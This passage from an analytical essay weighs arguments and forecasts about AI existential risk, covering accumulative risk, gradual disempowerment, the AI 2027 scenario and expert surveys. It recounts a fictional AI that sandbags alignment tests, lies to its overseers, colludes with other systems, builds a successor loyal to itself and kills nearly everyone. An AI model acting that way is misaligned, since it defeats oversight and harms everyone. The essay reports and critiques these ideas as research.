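Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

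Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts of a system, grows through feedback and may push the whole system past a threshold. She applies it to the economy, politics and the military. In one example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

Her analysis shows how harms that look separate could add up to something much worse, but not how likely this is. She does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie, and she leaves simulations, probabilities and early-warning signals to future research. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that is not evidence that the two are equally likely.

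The scenario also has two weak steps. First, Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the disturbance in her scenario, an attack that blacks out three continents, is enormous. Second, past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic's economic shock.

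The accumulative hypothesis still includes a critical threshold, the level of fragility at which the next shock becomes fatal. But no single decision pushes society past it, and people may not learn where it was until after the collapse.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires no trigger or collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

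In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would make what its new recipients wanted.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply revenue, administration and weapons, and predict protests early enough to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

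Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear as those communities failed. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could flourish even while it ruined the people it affected.

Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival, and a country that relies on human officers may fall behind one that doesn't. The process speeds up when people stop training for jobs they think AI will take, because this gives employers another reason to use AI.

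People might find it hard to notice that their choices mattered less and less, because they could still have high incomes, low crime and regular elections. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process may become irreversible because each remedy relies on another system that is also weakening. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. They could try to protect the payments by voting, but the companies would have money to spend on lobbying and persuasion.

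Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose their influence, but a weaker case that they could lose every realistic way to get it back. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Pensioners no longer supply labour, yet many governments go to great lengths to please them. These examples suggest that laws and habits can preserve influence for some time after the original reason for it has gone. They don't settle the matter, because both come from societies that still need most of their people to work.

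Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that disempowerment is inevitable. They believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They list the location of any tipping points as an open question.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a related danger in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact to make things much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He argues that each claim is plausible enough to investigate, but says he has not shown that such a catastrophe is inevitable or even more likely than not.

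His main contribution is to explain why the harms would interact. Some of them reduce society's ability to deal with the rest, in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
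- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Bales sees his work as complementary to Kasirzadeh's. She combines an abstract analysis of systems with one speculative story. He looks for mechanisms that are more concrete than her analysis and more general than her story, and he draws on different evidence. He says his model applies to a world in which, at first, no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. A software intelligence explosion could make change too fast to follow, but Bales thinks even a short period under these conditions would be worth preparing for.

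Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse after a trigger, while Bales describes three possible endings: a small group gains lasting control of the world, people hand most decisions to competing AI systems, or AI systems seize power from a society too weak to resist. The second is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The third combines gradual and decisive risk, since accumulated damage makes a takeover more likely to succeed.

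Bales deliberately leaves out effects that would reduce the danger, although he accepts, for example, that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. Leaving them out is reasonable when asking how things could go badly wrong, but it means we can't use his model to estimate how often they would.

### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. make a similar omission without justifying it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that all the feedback in their scenarios is positive, meaning it reinforces the danger. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down in a warming room. He argues that societies have often corrected themselves in this way, so a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

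Some of the missing feedback comes from people reinterpreting what AI is doing to them. When their beliefs change, they act differently, and this can alter events, much as a rumour can cause a bank run. It can also lead to organised action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines future politics split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who want to stop it.

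He also cites psychological research on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that he doubts disempowerment would take the same form everywhere.

If these reactions became strong enough to redirect AI development before the technology reached some feared threshold, the result would be what Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A prediction of disaster could then prove false because it led people to prevent the disaster.

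Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation at some length before arguing that both will weaken. But neither work considers how strong resistance would have to be, or what would happen if it grew with the damage.

His historical examples also partly support the other side. The machine-breakers lost, and British industry mechanised anyway. Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that societies might be unable to correct themselves when facing AI smarter than they are. He also accepts that disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

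### A model of erosion and repair

A small model can show how much resistance is enough. Let R be society's resilience, on a scale where 100 means undamaged, and suppose that society collapses if R falls to 40. AI-related harms remove 3 points a year. Each year, people also repair a share k of the existing damage, through regulation, strikes, better security and anything else that helps. Then

dR/dt = −3 + k(100 − R).

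Resilience stops falling when repair matches erosion, which happens when the damage reaches 3/k. If k is 10% a year, the damage levels off at 30 points and resilience settles at 70. If k is 4%, the damage would level off only at 75 points, which is past the collapse level, so society collapses after about 40 years. Society eventually collapses whenever k is below 5%.

| Year | Resilience with 10% repair | Resilience with 4% repair |
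|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 88 | 86 |
| 10 | 81 | 75 |
| 20 | 74 | 59 |
| 40 | 71 | 40 (collapse) |

With no repair, society would collapse after 20 years. A scenario that leaves out resistance can therefore predict disaster for a society that would in fact be safe, which supports Jedlička's criticism. But weak resistance only doubles the time to collapse, so showing that people will resist is not enough to show that a society will survive.

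Mobilisation can also do damage. Suppose it raises the repair rate from 4% to 6%, but the resulting conflict raises erosion from 3 points a year to 4. Resilience then falls towards about 33 points, and society still collapses. If erosion rises only to 3.5 points a year, resilience settles at about 42, just above the collapse level.

In the model, a shock can also become fatal without growing larger. Suppose a cyberattack reduces resilience by 25 points. In the society with 4% repair, an attack in year 10 lowers resilience from 75 to 50, and the society survives. The same attack in year 20 lowers it from 59 to 34, and the society collapses. The attack becomes fatal in year 16, when resilience drops below 65, even though nothing unusual happens that year and nobody makes a decisive choice.

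So far, the repair rate stays the same however weak society becomes. Bales's four mechanisms suggest that it would fall. The simplest way to include this is to multiply repair by R/100:

dR/dt = −3 + k(R/100)(100 − R).

If k is 12.5%, resilience falls from 100 and settles at 60. But if a shock pushes it below 40, repair can no longer keep up with erosion, and resilience continues to fall. The collapse level, previously an assumption, now follows from the equation. A small increase in erosion, from 3 points a year to anything above 3.125, would also eliminate the safe level. This is a tipping point like the one for ice sheets.

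Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies a similar process. People maintain their ability to solve unfamiliar problems by exploring and experimenting, and AI that simply supplies answers reduces this practice. With Battu's example values, the ability settles at about 95% of its maximum when nobody uses such AI, and at about 71% when the intensity of use is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above an intensity of about 0.58, it declines towards zero.

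How hard it is to recover depends on how far people cut back on AI. If they stop using it, their ability returns to its old level unless it has fallen below about 5%. If they cut back only to 0.5, it recovers only if it is still above 29%. These results assume that a skill is harder to rebuild when little of it remains, and under the opposite assumption recovery is smooth. Battu stresses that the decline is not inevitable, since AI that encourages people to explore would strengthen the ability.

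### What would distinguish the two kinds of risk

A trigger does not show whether decisive or accumulative risk caused a disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify the stock market's 2010 "flash crash" as a small example of a decisive failure. Trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, before people restored stability. But they note that the vulnerability behind such failures builds up beforehand, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario also has a trigger.

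A better test is whether the same event would have been fatal to a healthier society. A superintelligence able to defeat any defence would be fatal even then, but the cyberattack in year 10 of the model was not. Researchers could therefore compare how well societies recover from similar cyberattacks, blackouts and financial crises over time. Recovery that keeps getting slower or less complete would be evidence that risk is accumulating. Evidence for decisive risk would come mainly from AI systems themselves, such as a sudden jump in their ability to break through defences or signs that they are hiding their goals.

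In the second version of the model, slower recovery is a useful warning sign. When erosion is 2 points a year, resilience settles at 80, and society recovers half of a small loss in about 9 years. When erosion is 3 points a year, resilience settles at 60, and the same recovery takes about 28 years. In the first version, however, the speed of recovery depends only on k and stays the same until the collapse, so steady recovery times don't prove that society is safe.

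Gradual disempowerment would leave different traces. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of income that go to workers and to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The last measure is the most informative. It would count against the theory if governments went on responding to voters for decades while wages shrank as a share of income.

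Early signs might appear in ordinary workplaces. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams won business by being efficient while their work reflected human values less and less, people would already be losing influence. In Battu's model, good results on familiar tasks can hide a loss of skill, which is another reason to test people on unfamiliar problems without AI.

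### When action is still useful

If the risk is decisive, nearly all useful action has to come before the event. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for this case, like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends many monitoring bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise says much of the work comes after AI systems are in use, in managing how they enter society and making sure people's needs are met.

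Accumulative risk leaves more time to act, but delay still increases the danger. In the first version of the model, with 4% repair, if people raise the repair rate to 10% in year 10, resilience never falls below 70 and the 25-point cyberattack is never fatal. If they wait until year 30, resilience has dropped to about 48 and takes another 15 years to climb back to 65, so society is vulnerable for about 29 years in all. If such an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of one during that period is about 45%. A society that acts in year 30 therefore still has a better than even chance of avoiding a fatal attack, whereas one that never acts is sure to collapse by year 40.

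These decades might not be available. If AI progress accelerated by itself, the harms could grow within months, while institutions would still take years to repair. Slowing AI development would then also protect against accumulative risk by giving repairs time to work.

When weakness also reduces the ability to repair, people can lose the chance to recover, but the point at which this happens depends on what they can still do. In the second version of the model, once resilience has fallen to 30, people can reverse the decline only by raising k from 12.5% to more than 14.3%. At a resilience of 20, they would have to raise it to more than 18.75%.

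## What scenarios and forecasts can show about branching futures

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month. The story follows a single path until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be plotting against its makers. Nearly everyone dies in 2030 in one ending, while humanity survives and prospers in the other.

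A branching scenario puts the critical-juncture picture of existential risk into narrative form. It can show how a catastrophe might unfold, but its writers decide where the path forks and how many branches to describe.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the American field and focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it a month later. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and about 50 times as fast. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

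Agent-4 is misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and its trainers could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the system had been holding back on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest thoughts of deception and takeover, but these probes also raise false alarms. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

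In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. American and Chinese AI systems later create a joint successor, which controls a fast-growing robot economy. In mid-2030 the joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

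In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that let copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The president transfers rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 researchers have an aligned system, and its successors eventually make a deal with China's misaligned superintelligence.

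Two members changing their minds would reverse the committee's vote. But in the story's race ending, the point of no return comes later than the vote. After the committee chooses to race, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president turns them down. In December 2027, people could probably still switch off Agent-5 if they tried.

The slowdown vote doesn't guarantee safety either. It leads to the good ending only if the isolated copies give themselves away, researchers find a working alignment method within months, and nobody on the committee uses the new system to seize power. If each of these had an 80% chance, a vote to slow down would lead to the good ending about half the time.

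### What the two endings are meant to be

The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They found the second ending harder to write.

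According to an appendix to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the race ending follows what seemed most plausible to the writers, while the slowdown ending follows what they thought would most likely leave people in control. Because the writers used different criteria for the two endings, readers should not take them as equally likely. The writers consider slowing down the better choice at the fork, but they don't endorse many of the other decisions in either branch.

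A MIRI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, thought that only the scenario's race ending was realistic. They thought the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and is best read as an exercise in hope. They also expected fiercer competition than the story describes, with several companies close together at the front.

Others complained that the story pushes readers towards a policy. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, broadly accepted its timelines but argued that if one choice leads to abundance and the other to extinction, most people will ignore the disclaimers and read the story as endorsing the first. He thought it left out the main drawback of slowing down, that Chinese companies might win, and wanted an ending in which they do. A reader replied that slowing down also allows a rival to slow down, and that an unaligned Chinese system would be no deadlier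 than an unaligned American one.

Sergey's criticism is the stronger one as a point about the model. If American restraint could lead to a Chinese victory, a tree without that branch can't show whether restraint is wise. His other objection concerns the takeover, which depends on all the leading AI systems being copies of one another with a memory that people can't read. A variety of systems, some trained to look for deception, might catch a plot. But this would help only if those systems didn't collude, and in the race ending the American and Chinese systems reach a compromise.

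The AI Futures Project has since explored some of the missing branches. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

### Who decides where the forks go

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose its forks more systematically. In 2025 it published five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape AI development and kept nine, which they framed as yes-or-no questions. These included whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

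Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The researchers threw out sets they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, they assumed that the United States and China would start an AI arms race only if AI could automate AI research, which rules out 128 of the 512 sets. They also left out futures in which companies release powerful models openly and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think the omitted futures unlikely.

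The share of bad endings in such a collection therefore doesn't indicate the probability of disaster. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. The number of endings also depended on who advised the researchers. The arms-race scenario at first ended only in acute conflict, and they added a long, tense standoff after experts suggested it.

The forks also differ in whether people choose the branch. In the Centre's "Plateau" scenario, the path splits when a company completes a huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the run yields little and investment dries up. In the other, it does better, and a wave of cyberattacks follows as powerful AI spreads. The result depends on how much AI improves with more computing power, which nobody chooses. In *AI 2027*, a vote decides the path. A government can prepare for either result of a training run, but only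 a fork like the one in *AI 2027* gives it a choice of path.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they will do, though the group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments took no decisive action, but they act and delay it until 2040.

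ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a Japanese news report, describes a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models while people go on using existing ones. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium to manage AI. From 2030 to 2035 AI stays at or below the level of top human experts, and by 2035 it does about 85% of all work. Governments keep the limit until 2039 and relax it only after researchers have learned to train honest AI reliably and to verify that they have succeeded. The plan also makes AI research public so that companies and countries can check on one another.

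*AI 2040* also describes alternatives to Plan A. A summary by the company Timewell lists plans to sabotage China's AI projects, spend some of America's lead on safety, race at full speed, or halt development indefinitely. These alternatives get less space, and one of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project said in an online discussion that their stories are less detailed and trail off without a definite outcome. The same writer thought the indefinite halt might even be better than Plan A. Readers may prefer Plan A simply because its story is finished.

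Another reader asked why no branch has the American government take over the AI companies. The political motives would be strong, and the government has legal powers it might use. A critic in the online discussion worried that free publication would spread the kind of efficient methods that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban, which could defeat limits on data centres. Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow progress in algorithms.

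The plan still has some use despite these omissions. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, argues that most proposals for managing AI are too abstract to test, and that working one through in concrete detail can expose contradictions. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. A scenario can show whether a path is internally consistent, but not that other paths are impossible.

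### The arithmetic of stories

If a catastrophe scenario requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If there are instead ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both calculations are correct but easy to misuse, and sceptics tend to use the first while pessimists use the second.

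An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it, so a sceptic is wrong to treat the two probabilities as the same. The race ending of *AI 2027* includes a theft in February, a leaked memo, a 6–4 vote and a biological attack, but superintelligence could kill everyone without any of these. If five different stories each had an 11% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen would be 55%.

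Sceptics can also go wrong by estimating each step separately, because one cause can affect them all, as it can affect both alignment and oversight. If alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of the ten steps has a 98% chance of happening if it is hard and a 62% chance if it is easy, every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is about 41%.

Pessimists make the opposite mistake when they treat routes that share a condition as independent. Suppose all ten routes require superintelligence, people have only a 20% chance of building it, and each route then has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total risk can't exceed 20%. Splitting one route into two and giving each half the original 10% also exaggerates the danger. With eleven routes at 10%, the calculated total rises to 69%, although the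 actual risk is the same.

The same applies to stories of survival. The slowdown ending needs many things to go right, which is why the MIRI researcher finds it hard to believe. But people might survive in some way that nobody has written down, so the fact that one happy ending is improbable is only weak evidence that there are none.

Arithmetic also explains why a plausible story tends to run too fast. MIRI's researcher pointed out that *AI 2027* imagines the most likely next step each time, and compared this with the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Suppose a story has eight stages, each with a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking nine. The most likely single sequence has no delays and lasts 24 months, but it has only about a 6% chance of happening. The median length is 36 months, so a writer who always chose the most likely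 next step would place the ending a year before the median.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their website to prevent this misunderstanding. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

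### How firmly anyone knows the dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts and revises them often, so readers can check how stable the dates on a branch are. The forecasts in the table are for different milestones. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

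| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the *AI 2027* story | December 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the forecasters | Likely in 2027 |

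At the end of 2025 the forecasts moved later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo now said "around 2030". He said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the prediction.

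Meanwhile, the forecasts had started to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder more than a year earlier, three months after the group published its model. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier and wrote that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

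That confidence lasted less than three months. In November, METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

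The November forecast is better grounded than the earlier ones, since it uses measurements from inside a leading company, and several simple methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But much of it depends on one report. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case the same calculation gives only about 1.24. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would overturn their main conclusions.

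Within a year, the same people using much the same methods moved their dates back by a couple of years and then forward by about as much. The MIRI researcher predicted in 2025 that people would look back on the story as too fast, and for several months that seemed right. These swings show that nobody can place a fork in a particular month, or even a particular year, with much confidence. The forecasters still know something, because all their dates fall within a few years of one another and such short timelines have held up well.

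The plan in *AI 2040* has the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. Four months after publishing it, the group expected AI to overtake the best human researchers two years before the deal. Lifland and colleagues therefore want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development now, with an international agreement to follow. Their forecast supports conditional inevitability at most. It describes what will probably happen if nobody intervenes, and they published it to persuade people to intervene.

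### How much surveys and tournaments agree

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, yet its median was twice as high, so these figures are not precise. Both are still high for a catastrophe of this size, but far from certainty.

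From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade those who disagreed. The median forecast for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a gap that months of debate hardly narrowed.

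Both groups underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the institute checked four of the tournament's questions about AI, three on standard tests and one on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that summer, which it did. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts did better on AI, but people who were more accurate about the near future were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. These results are therefore a good reason to distrust slow AI timelines, but they give little help in choosing between the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

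The institute also began a panel of more than 300 experts who answer new questions about AI every month. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts gave an average 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI does years of research in weeks. They answered before the acceleration that METR measured in 2026.

### Whether any event would change people's minds

Forecasters who disagree about 2100 might still agree on an earlier event that would show who is right. Researchers use the institute's conditional-tree method to find such events. They ask an expert to name a development that would greatly change the expert's estimate of the risk, and then to give the probability of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. Each answer can lead to further questions, and the result is a tree whose forks are events chosen because they would change the expert's estimate.

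An overall risk estimate must equal the average of the risks on each branch, weighted by how likely each branch is. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise the risk to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the risk must fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. On average, learning whether the event happened moves this person's estimate by 8 percentage points. An event that would raise the risk to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would move it by an average of 1.6 points. The most frightening event in a scenario may therefore be less useful to watch than a likelier one with a smaller effect.

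The same test applies to the vote in *AI 2027*. Someone who puts the risk at 80% after a vote to race and 30% after a vote to slow down should care much more about the vote than someone who puts it at 95% and 90%, even though the second person is more afraid. The MIRI researcher, who doubts the slowdown ending, is closer to the second person's position than the story's writers are.

In a 2024 study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions in this way. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This is promising, but the group was small, and its members may not react to the answers as they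 expect.

The institute put the method to a harder test in an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI worked together to find out why. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among those worried about AI and 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups spent weeks reading, talking and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

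These forecasters found no event before 2030 that both sides expected to settle even much of their disagreement. They disagreed less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

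In 2026, a single report moved the AI Futures Project's forecast dates by a year or more. The report measured the speed of AI research, but the collaboration's participants never found a comparable measurement of whether people would keep control.

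## How much of the fatalism comes from the way the story is told

Most people encounter the arguments about AI catastrophe in manifestos, scenarios and headlines. Several researchers think these texts, more than the evidence, make the outcome seem fixed. Some have analysed the texts, and others have run experiments on readers.

### Warnings that sound like prophecies

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto-style text from each of three camps. They chose *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its views, to represent people who fear AI; "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for those who want to speed AI up; and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of the harm AI does now. They asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first,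 what role it gives to science and technology, and whether it leaves people any room to change AI's course.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the narratives of Andreessen, DAIR and MIRI. Andreessen treats free markets and new technology as the only way to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities organise against it, and MIRI expects extinction unless governments step in. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three rely on "a critical juncture logic", in which one radical intervention decides the outcome. They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic".

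Calling MIRI fatalistic is wrong if fatalism means believing that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does, because its staff propose ways to prevent extinction. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, but only if governments take no aggressive action soon. They want governments to build an "off switch", which would mean identifying the developers, tracking their chips, confining advanced work to monitored sites and agreeing on how to order a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by MIRI staff, goes further and proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

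Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for action, but they still count its text as deterministic because MIRI predicts disaster if nobody acts. By that standard, a doctor who says a patient will die of an infection without antibiotics is also a determinist. Nearly every warning has this form, which may be why they found determinism in every text they examined.

Their complaint about the range of remedies is stronger. A text that presents only one remedy can make every other measure look pointless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, considers several futures, including light regulation like today's and a world where countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except a global halt. Whether that conclusion is too narrow depends on how hard alignment is, which a study of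 MIRI's prose can't determine.

One passage in *The Problem* comes close to fatalism. Bensinger and colleagues think survival will probably require a long delay, perhaps long enough for several generations of researchers to work on alignment, and they find it "extremely unlikely" that the world has that much time. A reader could reasonably despair at this, but it is a forecast about what companies and governments will do, and the rest of the document is meant to change what they do.

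The same document also shows how phrasing can add certainty. Near the beginning, it calls extinction the "expected outcome" of building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like current methods. The last section says, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." The condition about methods returns a few lines later, but someone who remembers only the slogan will remember extinction as certain.

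Three texts are a small sample. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot and say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

### Beliefs about history

The texts so far concern what will happen if people build superintelligence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the belief that AI as capable as people is coming and will transform society. They call its believers "transformationalists" and its opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable.

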